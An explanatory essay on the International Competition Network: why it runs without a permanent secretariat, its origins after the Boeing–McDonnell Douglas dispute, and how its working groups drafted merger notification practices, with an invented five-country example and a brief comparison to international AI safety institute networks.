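# The International Competition Network: a regulators' network without a permanent secretariat, and its lessons for AI safety institutes

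## What the network does and what a secretariat is for

The International Competition Network (ICN), created in October 2001, is an association of the public agencies that enforce competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It has more than 140 member authorities, according to the French Autorité de la concurrence's *Call for expressions of interest* (2026), a notice inviting outside experts to take part. Members develop common guidance on investigating cartels, reviewing mergers and dealing with dominant firms, and each decides whether to follow it. The ICN has no headquarters or employees. Member agencies employ the people who do the work of its Secretariat.

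### Why competition authorities need one another

Cartels are the most straightforward part of a competition authority's work. A cartel is an agreement, usually secret, among firms that should be competing. The "hard core" forms, as ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) calls them, are price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation (sharing out customers or territories) and output restriction. Authorities raid offices and cultivate informants to uncover cartels. Many also run leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a firm that confesses and hands over evidence.

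In most systems of merger control, firms above a certain size must report a planned merger, a step called merger notification, and wait while the authority works out whether the combined firm would face too little competition. The authority may then clear the deal, block it or accept a remedy, such as the sale of one of the overlapping businesses. Authorities also act against a single dominant firm that abuses its position, for instance through contracts that stop its customers from buying elsewhere, a field competition lawyers call unilateral conduct. Outside their casework, most authorities advise their own governments against laws that restrict competition without good reason, which they call advocacy.

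The Hong Kong Competition Commission counts more than 130 jurisdictions with competition laws, and no world authority oversees them. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes regulation in fields such as competition, banking and securities as still mainly domestic, even when the firms are international.

Suppose two lift manufacturers that sell in fifty countries agree to merge. They must notify the authority in each country where the deal meets local thresholds, which may mean dozens of authorities, each with its own forms, deadlines and legal test. One may clear the merger in a month while another is still asking for documents half a year later. If a single large jurisdiction forbids the deal, the firms will often abandon it everywhere. A cartel between the same firms could raise prices in all fifty countries. If one authority raids one firm's head office on its own,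 the raid alerts the other firm, which then has time to destroy evidence abroad.

Authorities coordinate such cases mostly outside the ICN. At the event described in George Washington University's *Antitrust Enforcement Trends*, an American enforcement official named the usual channels: mutual legal assistance treaties, agreements between agencies and day-to-day contact. Members do not use the network to cooperate on specific cases, according to a factsheet from the ICN (2022), although officials who have met through it may find it easier to contact one another. The network instead helps authorities move towards common standards before a case arises, a process known in the field as convergence. If authorities ask for similar information on similar timetables and analyse it in similar ways, parallel reviews should cost less and contradict one another less often.

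Only agencies can join the network, not governments. The ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025), the rules that members adopted on 9 May 2025, allows membership for any national or multinational agency that enforces competition law, including the agency of a customs territory such as Hong Kong. A country with two authorities may have two members, as the United States does with its Department of Justice and its Federal Trade Commission. This helps explain why the ICN had more authorities than jurisdictions in April 2022, when it counted 141 authorities from 129 jurisdictions.

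Five standing working groups do most of the work. They cover mergers, cartels, unilateral conduct, advocacy and agency effectiveness (how to run an authority well), and they confer mainly by conference call and e-mail, according to the European Commission's page *International Competition Network (ICN)*. The Commission also uses the page to recruit non-governmental advisers. These lawyers, economists, academics and business or consumer representatives contribute by invitation and without pay. A Steering Group of some twenty member agencies sets priorities and approves the groups' output, which the network calls work products. These include recommended practices, investigators' manuals, survey reports and training material.

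Under its framework, the ICN has no rule-making function, and members decide "whether and how" to implement its guidance. Because the guidance is not binding, authorities will follow it only if it is useful and reasonably current, which depends a good deal on the people who organise the writing and revising.

### The jobs of a secretariat

Any body that meets regularly creates office work, and the neighbouring field of privacy regulation has a good list of it. In 2018 the worldwide forum of privacy regulators, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), was debating whether to create a permanent secretariat. ICDPPC's *Backgrounder on Permanent Secretariat* (2018), which Canada's privacy commissioner prepared for that debate, describes the secretariat's work. The conference's rules firmly required the secretariat only to keep the files. In practice it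 also drew up agendas for the executive committee, processed applications from prospective members and conference hosts, passed messages between working groups and the membership, ran the website and newsletter, and advised each new host on what earlier meetings had preferred or decided.

The ICN's Secretariat has similar duties, but it also helps with funding and elections. It sends members an annual request for contributions and reports to the Steering Group on the state of the funds. When the Steering Group chooses its chair by secret ballot, members e-mail their votes to the Secretariat. If a candidate comes from the Secretariat's own agency, ICN rules require members to send them to the outgoing chair's office instead, a precaution that an office with its own independent staff would seldom need.

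Large secretariats help to draft an organisation's decisions, which small ones typically do not. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined 150 intergovernmental organisations and set the threshold between small and large secretariats at 50 staff. Small secretariats typically prepare meetings, translate, give legal advice and handle public relations. Large ones also have policy divisions, which help to write and carry out the organisation's decisions.

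Member agencies do the ICN's substantive drafting project by project, and the list of the Secretariat's main functions does not include it. The French authority led the work on a checklist for interim measures, the temporary orders that an authority can impose before a case is over, and the British authority led the revision of a chapter on mergers with failing firms. By contrast, Isolde Lueckenhausen, an official on loan from the Australian authority to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), led the drafting of the *OECD/ICN Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021). Unlike the ICN, the OECD has a permanent staff in Paris that a borrowed official can join.

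Knowledge is easily lost when the work moves from one agency to another. The authority that chaired the privacy conference also supplied its secretariat, so the secretariat changed at least every four years and usually sooner. The Canadian paper warned of lost expertise, momentum and "institutional memory". Part of the cause was that the conference's website had no members-only section, so non-public documents reached the next chair only if the previous chair passed them on.

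### Three ways of getting the work done

Networks of regulators are common. The OECD's *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation* draws on information about 144 of them. They differ a good deal in how they staff their secretariats.

A stand-alone secretariat is a permanent office with its own staff and budget. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, to which the world's securities regulators belong, has one in Madrid. According to the ICDPPC paper, it had 28 staff, six of them on loan from national regulators, and revenue of €5 million in 2016, nearly all from membership fees. Such staff stay on when the chair changes, and they do not answer to just one member. But they need a legal employer and someone to pay them. The securities organisation needed a private act in Quebec to incorporate and a Spanish law to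 exempt it from income tax. Some privacy regulators worried that fees would burden poorer authorities, and others doubted that their national rules on public spending would let them pay.

With a hosted secretariat, one or more members do the work using their own staff and money. Spain's data protection agency serves the Ibero-American privacy network permanently, whereas the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network moves the job to another country about every three years, at that country's expense. The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities collect an annual fee, which in 2018 was C$2,000, or half that for smaller authorities, and pass two-thirds of the proceeds to the host. Hosting is quick to set up and raises few legal questions, but the service depends on the host's budget and priorities, and the cost can deter small agencies from volunteering. In the privacy conference, the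 chair also had to provide the secretariat, so the cost could keep small agencies from leading the network as well.

Some networks assign the work to nobody. In 2018 the International Conference of Information Commissioners, whose members oversee freedom-of-information laws, had no chair, no executive committee and no permanent website. Each conference host built its own site. The conference's past resolutions seemed to be publicly available only on one member's website.

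A member agency hosts the ICN's secretariat, which is not a stand-alone body, though the network has at times described this arrangement unclearly. The 2022 factsheet states that the network has "no formal Secretariat or premises", then adds that a member agency provides centralised secretarial support. The ICN says its informality avoids the administrative trappings of an intergovernmental body. The 2025 rules are clearer, providing for a Secretariat that one Steering Group member, the anchor agency, oversees and other members help to run. A September 2025 presentation by the ICN (2025) lists the Secretariat's contact address at the Italian authority. Members pay no compulsory fee, but the rules say they "are encouraged" to provide financial and in-kind contributions, among other things.

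Government AI institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, now face the same choice. In November 2024 a group of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without a secretariat. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its Network Coordinator, which looks like a step towards hosting. The institutes' problem resembles that of the competition authorities. A single company's model is used in many countries at once, and each institute examines it under its own government's mandate. Agreed testing methods could spare them duplicated work and contradictory findings, but someone has to write those methods down, revise them as the models change and remember why an earlier version was dropped.

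### Four yardsticks for lasting work

The survival of such an arrangement is weak evidence that it works. Debre and Dijkstra count an organisation as still existing if it has at least three member states, holds a plenary session once every ten years and keeps a secretariat with an address. An organisation could meet these criteria while producing nothing for nine years. Four stricter measures are more informative for a network whose product is advice.

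*Regular output* means finished work every year. By May 2026, the ICN's working year had produced the interim-measures checklist, a toolkit for authorities that want to monitor food prices and a collection of training materials, among other things. The network's own annual statement lists these and also gives a lot of space to webinars and workshops. Those are useful, but completed documents are a better measure of output because an agreed text is harder to produce and leaves more behind.

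*Upkeep of old output* is harder to see from outside. ICN's *WP Catalogue* (2026), updated on 2 September of that year, still lists documents from 2014 and 2015. One consists largely of tables in which agencies described how their own countries check laws and policies for harm to competition, and such tables begin to go out of date as soon as one of those countries changes its law. Old documents can still be useful, since a sound principle of merger analysis can last for decades, but someone has to check them. In September 2025 the working groups on agency effectiveness and unilateral conduct both planned to review their existing products, and the merger group was revising three chapters of its recommended practices, according to the ICN presentation. In the annual statement the following May, the merger section listed one of the three as updated, the chapter on failing firms, while the foreword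 also listed market definition.

*Use by members* matters most and is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be a country that changed its law or procedure to match a recommended practice and would not otherwise have done so. It is rarely possible to prove that the recommendation caused the change, because legislators also borrow from the European Union, the United States and one another. The ICN describes its merger notification work as very successful and its cartel work as influential on leniency programmes around the world, but these claims need outside support because the ICN is an interested party. Its rules also encourage members to answer an annual request about their use of its work, but this can produce only self-reported figures.

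*Survival of changes in leadership and politics* is most relevant to hosting, because hosts are agencies whose heads leave and whose governments can cut or abolish them. Andreas Mundt of the German authority chaired the Steering Group from 2013 until May 2025. Andrea Marván of the Mexican authority then took over (ICN, 2026). By the next annual conference, her agency was the National Antitrust Commission, which had replaced the Federal Economic Competition Commission.

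Research on formal organisations gives some reason to worry that a network without its own staff may not last. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, which runs from 1815 to 2014, 36 of the 150 organisations died outright, and secretariat size was the only significant variable that explained which ones. Flexible treaty terms and wars between members made no difference. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that larger secretariats help organisations survive because officials broker compromises among quarrelling states and have jobs to defend. They also concede that powerful states may invest in the organisations they mean to keep, in which case a large staff would partly reflect those states' support. Their sample leaves out bodies like the ICN, whose members are not states, but they think the result raises questions about the durability of informal and networked designs. The ICN has lasted 25 years without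 its own staff. That counts only somewhat against the worry, because networks that folded tend to leave little trace.

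## Before October 2001: why competition authorities chose a network without a secretariat

By 2000 more than 80 countries had comprehensive competition laws, according to the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee's *Executive Summary* of a report that outside experts wrote for the US Department of Justice. A century earlier only the United States had such a law, and most of the competition laws in force in 2000 dated from the 1990s. Konrad von Finckenstein, who ran Canada's Competition Bureau from 1997 to 2003 and became the ICN's first chair, recalls in *Designing The ICN* (2021) that the World Bank encouraged this trend by making a competition regime a condition of its credit.

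More than 60 countries also had merger control, and they increasingly applied it to deals between foreign firms. Companies announced about $3.4 trillion of mergers worldwide in 1999, a record at the time, and some merging firms had to notify a dozen or more authorities. The committee found that authorities reviewing the same merger mostly reached compatible decisions, but the rare conflict could escalate to the US president.

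### The Boeing dispute

In December 1996 Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas for about $15 billion. Only three companies competed in the world market for large airliners. Boeing had 64% of outstanding orders by value and McDonnell Douglas about 6%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible*. Airbus, a European consortium, had the rest.

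In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation on 1 July 1997 without opposing the deal. Its staff had interviewed more than forty airlines, and almost all said that McDonnell Douglas no longer influenced competition in airliners. The FTC did find Boeing's recent 20-year exclusive contracts with three big American airlines potentially troubling, since they closed about 11% of the market to its rivals. But it treated the contracts as a separate matter and said it would monitor them.

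The European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the whole European Union, thought the contracts made the merger worse. American officials lobbied hard against a prohibition. On 13 July the Departments of Defense and Justice warned the Commission that blocking the merger could harm US defence interests, and President Clinton hinted at trade retaliation. Shortly before the deadline, Boeing agreed not to enforce the exclusive terms and, with one exception, to sign no new exclusive contracts for ten years. It also agreed to license to competitors some technology that McDonnell Douglas had developed with government money. The Commission cleared the merger on 30 July. Boeing (1997) still complained that the Europeans should have shown more deference to the FTC.

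Many people on each side of the Atlantic assumed that the other side was protecting its own manufacturer. In *Antitrust Regulation Across National Borders* (1998), Eleanor Fox, a law professor who served on the advisory committee, argued that each authority had applied its own law in good faith. The American authority had to decide whether the merger would leave customers worse off. The European authority also had to consider whether a dominant firm would gain an unfair advantage over its rivals, and the contracts mattered a good deal to that question. Fox also pointed out that one of the five FTC commissioners had disagreed with the majority about McDonnell Douglas's prospects.

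If she was right, closer contact between the two authorities would not have prevented the dispute, because the difference lay in their laws. They already had a cooperation agreement and had used it to exchange formal notices and letters. The difference came up again in 2001, when the Commission blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell that the American authorities had accepted. That September, a month before the ICN's launch, Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner, promised better coordination on a visit to Washington (eWeek, *Monti Seeks Better Antitrust Relations with U.S*, 2001).

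### Binding rules or an existing forum

The European answer was to write competition rules into the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can take one another to dispute panels. Ian John and Joshua Gray trace the idea's history in a 2012 article for the American Bar Association's magazine *Antitrust*. In 1995 a group of experts convened under Monti's predecessor, Karel Van Miert, proposed starting with general principles, such as non-discrimination, and later adding common rules that WTO panels could enforce. The next year, at a ministerial meeting in Singapore, the Europeans asked only for transparency, cooperation and an enforceable rule against cartels. The United States and much of the developing world resisted.

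Joel Klein, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, set out the American objections in a 1998 newspaper article, *No monopoly on antitrust*. Roughly half of the WTO's 130-odd members had no competition law, he wrote, so any text they could agree on would be weak and would lend respectability to weak national laws. He also argued that WTO panels would end up second-guessing prosecutors and judges and handling business secrets, with no experience of either. A majority of the advisory committee also opposed WTO competition rules, partly because it worried that trade negotiators might give up sound competition standards in exchange for concessions on something else. Fox noted that the American position was awkward, because Clinton had threatened to take the Boeing dispute to the WTO, which his officials considered unsuitable for antitrust.

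The WTO's failure to agree on a new round of trade talks at Seattle in 1999 made the European plan less likely but did not end it. Monti told members of the European Parliament in early 2001 that he wanted both a WTO agreement and an informal forum, according to Agence Europe's *Mr Monti discusses international dimension of Community competition policy before MEPs*. The WTO's working group on competition held four formal meetings in 2002, after the ICN started. The Europeans at first saw the network as an addition to binding rules, while the Americans mostly wanted it as a substitute.

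The OECD already had a competition committee with a good reputation. In a Brussels speech, *Time for a Global Competition Initiative?*, Klein (2000) credited the OECD's recommendation against hard-core cartels with helping to start a surge in enforcement. But the OECD had only 29 members at the time of the advisory committee's report, and Klein complained that even observer status depended on policies unrelated to how seriously a country took antitrust. No government had ever used the OECD's 1986 procedure for settling disputes between governments, perhaps because both sides had to agree to start it. The OECD did try to reach beyond its members by inviting officials from nearly 20 developing and transition economies to a world forum in Paris on 17 and 18 October 2001 (Agence Europe, *First World Forum on Competition*, 2001), one week before the ICN's launch.

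Developing countries had more influence in the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where government experts met regularly to discuss competition policy. The conclusions of their July 2001 meeting show roughly how such a body worked (UNCTAD, 2001). The experts asked the secretariat to revise four of its papers in light of governments' comments and to study whether a model cooperation agreement was possible. The ICN's founders wanted to avoid this arrangement, in which staff wrote the papers and governments commented on them.

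### From an advisory report to a launch

Klein and Attorney General Janet Reno had appointed the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee, usually called ICPAC, in November 1997, four months after the Boeing decision. Its twelve members reported in February 2000. The report's last chapter, *Preparing for the Future*, recommended that the United States explore a "Global Competition Initiative", in which officials, companies and non-governmental organisations from rich and poor countries could discuss the whole field of competition policy. The committee saw the meetings of G-7 economics ministers as a possible model, because those governments had built consensus without a permanent staff.

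ICPAC's "virtual organization" would still have had "minimal dedicated staff", and ICPAC expected help from governments and from bodies such as the OECD, whose analysis the new forum could use. It also suggested a panel of experts to report on disputes between countries, and it wanted competition officials to stay in touch with trade policy. The ICN's founders kept the consultation but dropped the panel and left out trade. Some critics found even ICPAC's report too timid. In *After Seattle*, Mark Warner (2000), a lawyer in the OECD's trade directorate, complained that ICPAC seemed to expect the big questions to go away if the mechanics of enforcement gradually improved. He was right that the report was modest, though a more ambitious plan would have needed the agreement that governments had just failed to reach in Seattle.

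Committee members did not know whether the Justice Department would take up the idea. Klein did so in a speech in Brussels in September 2000, suggesting that interested jurisdictions and the existing international organisations start with a joint working group. Monti also backed the plan, and in February 2001 the International Bar Association brought more than 40 senior officials and practitioners to Ditchley Park in England to discuss it. The association then set up a steering committee under William Rowley, a Canadian lawyer. *IBA takes lead in creation of a new competition forum* (Towler, 2001) reports that Rowley talked about the cost of differing merger procedures. Private lawyers and their clients, who stood to benefit from simpler merger filings, pushed for the forum from the beginning.

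In March Monti described his plan. Agence Europe's *Monti sketches out structure and working of future World Forum on Competition* (2001) lists his conditions, including that the forum should not be a new institution that might weaken the OECD or the WTO, and that a "hard core" of participants should steer it. The Bush administration had meanwhile taken office, and its antitrust officials, Charles James at the Justice Department and Timothy Muris at the FTC, endorsed the project that summer.

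Officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the ICN on 25 October 2001, at the Fordham Corporate Law Institute's annual antitrust conference in New York. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Zambia. James told reporters that the ICN was not a "bricks-and-mortar" organisation and would be "all antitrust, all the time", according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Foreign Antitrust Officials Launch International Competition Network* (2001). The launch came twenty months after the ICPAC report. A treaty organisation would probably have taken much longer, since governments would have had to ratify the treaty and fund the organisation.

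### What the 2001 Memorandum provided

The founders adapted their constitution from that of the International Marketing Supervision Network (later the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network), which consumer-protection agencies had created in 1992. A different agency chaired that network each year, hosting and paying for the annual conference and providing a secretariat.

Under the International Competition Network's *Memorandum on the Establishment and Operation*, the host of each annual conference would organise and pay for it, while the chair of the Steering Group would "undertake the necessary secretarial duties", keep the list of contacts and answer questions about the network. An agency could therefore host a conference without also having to run the network for a year.

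Only competition agencies could be members, as today, and only members took part in internal decisions. Outside advisers could join working groups but not lead them. The Steering Group, whose members served two-year terms, would propose projects, write a work plan and timetable for each, and recommend who should lead it. The full membership would then approve the plans. The founders expected each conference to concentrate on two to four projects, and they chose merger control across several jurisdictions and competition advocacy as the first topics.

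The Memorandum contains no budget or membership fee. Apart from the host's costs, every agency and adviser would pay its own expenses. For agencies that could not afford to attend, "the possibility of financing the cost of participation would be appropriately considered", but the Memorandum does not specify who would pay.

The text discusses the secretariat only briefly. The founders did not plan a permanent one "for the time being" because of the "project-oriented working group structure". This wording left open the possibility of creating one later. Fourteen years later, William Kovacic (2015), whom von Finckenstein counts among the network's leading drivers, was still asking whether it would acquire a "formal, stand-alone secretariat".

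### The founders' case

Von Finckenstein gave a blunter reason in the ICN's 20th-anniversary publication, writing that a secretariat "inevitably drives the agenda and produces the main work product". In *Designing The ICN* he attributes this view to experience with the OECD, UNCTAD and the WTO. Permanent staff have time to prepare papers, whereas agency officials have cases to run, so the staff tend to write the first draft and the officials comment on it. Whoever writes the first draft usually settles much of the final text. The founders wanted competition enforcers to do the drafting, together with private practitioners, in working groups each led by one agency.

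They also wanted those people to speak as experts and not as representatives of their governments. At the first annual conference, in Naples in 2002, one delegate objected to proposed practices on merger review because they conflicted with his country's law, although he personally agreed with them. When colleagues assured him in public that they wanted only his expert opinion, he voted in favour, and von Finckenstein remembers other delegates visibly relaxing. The story is about agency membership more than staffing, but the founders linked the two. A body with paid staff would have needed public money, which would probably have brought closer supervision by governments.

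A man who helped to design the network, and is proud of it, wrote these recollections about twenty years later. His anniversary piece also misdates the Fordham launch to 2000 and ICPAC's recommendation to 1997. Statements from the time focus more on cost and on rivalry with existing bodies. Angelo Cardani, a senior aide to Monti, told European Voice that a costly set-up would "kill the initiative" (Chapman 2001), and Monti did not want to undercut the OECD or the WTO. The founders may well have worried about control from the start, but they could also have reached the same design just because it was cheap and offended nobody.

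Von Finckenstein attributes the network's early speed partly to its lack of a secretariat. Three groups finished work within a year, in time for approval at Naples. But the subjects were also a major reason for this speed. John and Gray note that private lawyers, agencies and the OECD had already done substantial work on merger procedures, and that the early projects dealt with practical problems on which views were converging. A small, competent staff might have worked just as quickly on these subjects.

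In practice, the founders relied on Canada's Competition Bureau, which von Finckenstein calls the de facto secretariat. He says that it handled logistics and messages and had no say in the work products. But the bureau also "held the pen" for the founding documents while its head chaired the Steering Group, so it had considerable influence over the rules that everyone else would work under. The new network needed fewer staff partly because much of the preparation took place on the margins of OECD meetings and competition conferences, which other organisations had arranged.

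### Who would set the agenda, remember and help

Developing countries had reason to suspect that a network without its own staff would be run by the agencies that had staff to spare. Cardani himself warned that the forum must not become a place where the richest countries talked down to the others. He said some authorities could afford a couple of computers but no travel. The interim steering group consisted of the European Union and 13 countries, ten of which belonged to the OECD. The other three were Israel, South Africa and Zambia.

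On this point von Finckenstein's account supports the critics. He writes that the founders "worried greatly" about keeping the agencies with the most expertise in charge, and that they wanted to avoid UNCTAD's situation, where in his view the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, had too much influence. So they let each Steering Group draw up the list of its own successors, with some turnover and some regional variety. Under the Memorandum, the Steering Group also identified projects and drafted conference agendas. The founders had given control of the agenda to a largely self-selecting group of agencies instead of a secretariat. An authority that disliked the resulting guidance could ignore it, but could not so easily get its own problems onto the agenda.

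The Memorandum put the previous and next conference hosts on each year's planning committee, so that lessons and unfinished work would not be lost when the host changed. This was a sensible precaution for conferences, but it did not cover the rest of the network's files, which would presumably move with the chair. The Memorandum also had the chair rotate every year, which would have made the problem worse. The founders ignored that rule from the start. Von Finckenstein chaired the network from October 2001 until August 2003, so one agency kept the job and provided continuity for the first two years.

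Help for new authorities was the weakest part of the design. Klein had called for a larger, coordinated commitment to technical assistance, and Cardani had said that a forum only for developed countries "would not be worth doing". The Memorandum promised to spread experience and good practice but provided no trainers or money. In *The International Competition Network*, Kraus and Coppola count 59 agencies at the Seoul conference in April 2004, when the network had about 85 members. Travel costs may explain some of the absences. Kraus and Coppola, who worked at the FTC and took part in the ICN from its beginning, also report that members had by then written an advocacy toolkit that new agencies used widely. Members had also held a workshop for donors, providers and recipients of technical assistance, and had begun to study which kinds of assistance worked best.

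## 2001 to 2009: how working groups wrote recommended practices

Between 2002 and 2006, ICN members adopted 13 recommended practices on merger notification and review, according to *One network's effect* (Coppola, 2011). Each practice is a rule of one or two sentences, followed by explanatory comments that the network can update later. A subgroup of the merger working group wrote the practices. Kraus and Coppola belonged to that subgroup, and their 2004 account describes how officials and outside experts in different countries agreed on a text without a central office.

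### Proposals and first drafts

Under the International Competition Network's founding Memorandum, the Steering Group chose the projects, but any member could propose one at the annual conference, and the Steering Group could ask outside advisers for ideas. Its plan for each project had to name the intended product and suggest sources of information. Any agency could join a project. Merger control was on the agenda from the launch, so the subgroup working on it mainly had to decide which parts of the procedure to address first. Officials and private practitioners both helped to choose them.

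A core group of non-governmental advisers wrote the first draft of each practice, and the agencies discussed it and asked for changes. Once the agencies had made some progress, the subgroup sent the text to a wider circle of advisers and brought their comments back to the agencies' discussion. By 2004 thirteen agencies were taking an active part, some with long experience of merger control and some with very little. The OECD and advisers from the main bar and business organisations also took part.

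The founders had rejected a secretariat partly because they wanted officials to do more than comment on other people's drafts. On merger notification, officials still only commented, and the drafters were mostly practitioners whose clients had to make the filings. The agencies still had more control than they would have had in an older organisation, because they led the subgroup and discussed the text every week. The OECD's competition committee met three times a year, and UNCTAD's competition experts met once a year.

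Participants held the weekly discussions by telephone, e-mailed between calls and occasionally met in person. Weekly calls over three years would add up to about 150, a large commitment for an agency with a handful of lawyers. The calls could also be hard to run. In the Hungarian Competition Authority's *20 years history of ICN Annual Conferences* (2021), David Lewis, the South African official who chaired the network in 2009, remembers telephone meetings of 50 "opinionated lawyers and economists". The network worked in English, which presumably made it harder for some members to debate wording quickly. Several members later volunteered to translate finished documents into Chinese, French, Spanish and other languages.

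Firms planning a merger had trouble finding out what each country's law required. A central office would normally collect this information, but the subgroup instead asked every member with merger control to put its laws and regulations on its own web page and to fill in a standard form covering matters such as filing thresholds. The ICN then needed only a page of links and forms on its site, which by 2004 covered more than 55 jurisdictions. Because each agency maintained its own page, nobody had to follow legal changes in dozens of countries, but readers depended on each agency to keep its page up to date.

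The ICN rules of 2025 keep most of this procedure, and any member can still join any project. The biggest changes are to leadership and approval. Up to four agencies now chair each working group, with staggered three-year terms so that they do not all change at once. The chairs can ask other agencies to lead particular projects. The Steering Group, rather than the full membership, now approves the groups' proposed work.

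### What outside advisers contributed

Advisers knew things that officials did not, because an authority sees only its own filings, while merging firms and their lawyers know what it costs to file the same deal in a dozen countries. Kovacic and his FTC colleague Hugh Hollman, writing shortly before the network's tenth anniversary, thought the merger group would have been "dramatically" less productive without private-sector advisers, especially lawyers who handled cross-border deals. Some advisers also promoted the finished practices in speeches and articles, and the American Bar Association helped pay for poorer agencies to attend meetings.

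They also had an interest in the result, because companies that merge want fewer filings and shorter waits, and the practices recommended both. The recommendations could still be sound, since an authority also wastes staff time when it reviews mergers that barely affect its economy. But customers, who stand to lose if a harmful merger escapes review, had much less representation. Hollman and Kovacic repeatedly heard from agencies, particularly in countries moving from central planning to markets, that the network needed more academics and consumer groups to balance the companies and law firms.

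The second annual conference, in Mérida, Mexico, in June 2003, was attended by 123 agency representatives and 101 advisers, observers and special guests. Until 2004 the network kept advisers out of the smaller discussion sessions at these conferences. Under the 2025 rules, advisers can still contribute to draft recommended practices. They take part by invitation, after consultation with any member that may have an interest in their participation, and they may not speak for the network.

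### Consensus and the annual conference

The founding Memorandum called the network "consensus-based" but did not define consensus. In practice, the subgroup tried to settle disagreements on its calls and then put three or four finished practices to each annual conference, which therefore served as a deadline. Members also used the conference to confirm the Steering Group, discuss draft work plans and choose working group leaders for the coming year. Steering Group representatives were to meet once between conferences each year to check on progress.

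Agreement was easier because the practices were not binding. Germany, Italy, Korea and Spain were important members of the subgroup, though Coppola notes that their own laws or procedures departed from the practices at the time. A government negotiating a treaty would have wanted exceptions for those laws. The officials, like the delegate whom von Finckenstein remembers from Naples, could accept the standard and leave reform for later.

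Even so, one objection could delay a text. Coppola reports that when the practices came before the membership, an official from a smaller agency objected to some wording, and that the members did not adopt them at that meeting but amended them the following year to meet the objection. This seems to conflict with the Italian authority's recollection, in the Hungarian history, that approving the first set of practices was the greatest achievement of the 2002 conference in Naples. The two accounts may both be right if the objection concerned only part of the text. This is a guess based on the dates in the International Competition Network's *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification Procedures*. Of the comments written in September 2002, only those on how to measure a merger's local connection also have an amendment date, June 2003.

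Coppola concludes that a dissenting agency had considerable power. One incident is weak evidence for that, and the power came late in the process. An agency with nobody on the weekly calls would first see a text after the others had spent months on it, and could then object only by delaying everyone else. Under the 2025 rules, working groups still proceed by consensus, but if they cannot reach it, they can set out the different views in the document.

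### The rules on merger notification

The Naples conference, in September 2002, approved eight general principles, such as transparency and equal treatment of foreign firms, and the first three practices. These covered the link between a merger and the country reviewing it, the thresholds for filing, and the timing of filing. A practice on review periods followed in June 2003. By the Seoul conference in April 2004 there were eleven, including practices on the information firms must supply, procedural fairness, confidentiality and cooperation between authorities. The last two dealt with remedies and the powers an agency needs.

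Competition lawyers call the link between a merger and a country a *nexus*. Under the 2002 practice, a country should require notification only if the merger is likely to have a significant, direct and immediate economic effect there. A law can test for this by requiring that at least two of the merging parties have significant sales or assets in the country, or by applying a threshold only to the business being acquired, provided the threshold is high enough to exclude trivial cases. In both cases, only the sales of the business that changes hands should count, not those of the parent company selling it. A law may add a condition about worldwide turnover, but worldwide turnover alone should never be enough to require notification.

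The practice on thresholds requires objective criteria, such as sales or assets, and rules out market share, because calculating a share requires first deciding what the market is. A maker of industrial pumps may have 35% of the market for industrial pumps and 20% of the market for all pumps, and economists can argue for months about which market matters. That argument belongs in the review, but firms need to know beforehand whether they have to file, and they should be able to find out from their ordinary accounts. A law should therefore specify what to measure, in what area and over what period, for example sales within the country in the last calendar year.

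Under the timing practice, firms can file as soon as they can show that they genuinely intend to merge, for instance with a letter of intent, without waiting for a signed contract. The practice also recommends against filing deadlines in countries that forbid firms to complete a merger before the review ends. Firms in those countries already have a good reason to file promptly, and a deadline of a week or so after signing can prevent them from coordinating their filings in different countries. Where firms may complete a merger during the review, a deadline is acceptable if it gives them reasonable time to file.

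The 2003 practice on review periods recommends that countries that make firms wait before merging set an initial review of six weeks or less and an extended review that ends within six months of the first filing. Most mergers are harmless, so most should need only the initial review. The time limits also help authorities examining the same merger to exchange views, since they are more likely to be at the same stage. Members later revised these recommendations, and *ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures* contains amendments from 2017 and 2018.

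### One merger in five countries

An invented example shows what the nexus and threshold rules change. Alder, a pump maker with worldwide sales of €8 billion, agrees to buy Birch, a smaller pump maker with worldwide sales of €600 million. Countries A to D require a filing when the firms' combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion. Country E requires one when their combined share of a local market reaches 30%.

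Suppose all five countries then adopt thresholds in line with the ICN practices. Each now requires a filing only if both firms have local sales of at least €50 million, or if the firm being bought has local sales of at least €150 million.

| Country | Alder's local sales | Birch's local sales | Filing under the old test? | Filing under the local-sales test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 million | €200 million | Yes, worldwide sales | Yes |
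| B | €700 million | €80 million | Yes, worldwide sales | Yes |
| C | €300 million | €1 million | Yes, worldwide sales | No |
| D | None | €2 million | Yes, worldwide sales | No |
| E | €40 million | None | Yes, 35% market share | No |

*All firms, countries and figures are invented.*

The number of filings falls from five to two. The firms no longer file in Country D, where the merger changes only the ownership of a business with €2 million in sales. In Country E, they no longer have the difficult task of defining the market before they know whether to file. Alder has 35% of that country's market for industrial pumps but only 20% of its market for all pumps, so under the old test the duty to file depended on which market its lawyers used. A cautious lawyer would probably have filed anyway.

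The timing rules help with the two remaining filings. If the firms file in both countries on 1 March, each authority should finish its initial review by 12 April. An authority that needs an extended review should finish it by 1 September.

Birch sells nothing in Country E, but it might have been planning to enter the market and compete with Alder. In that case the merger removes a future rival, yet the local-sales test doesn't require anyone to report it. The subgroup conceded in its comments that a dominant local firm might buy a foreign company that could have become a competitor, but it argued that a threshold designed to catch such deals would also catch many more harmless ones.

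The comments allowed one exception, which let a country base a very high threshold on the buyer's local sales alone if its authority could not challenge mergers that firms did not have to notify. The exception appears in the comments that members amended in 2003, so it may have been the concession to the smaller agency. Members removed it in 2017, which Competition Policy International (2017) described as a significant change.

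### Cartels, advocacy and dominant firms

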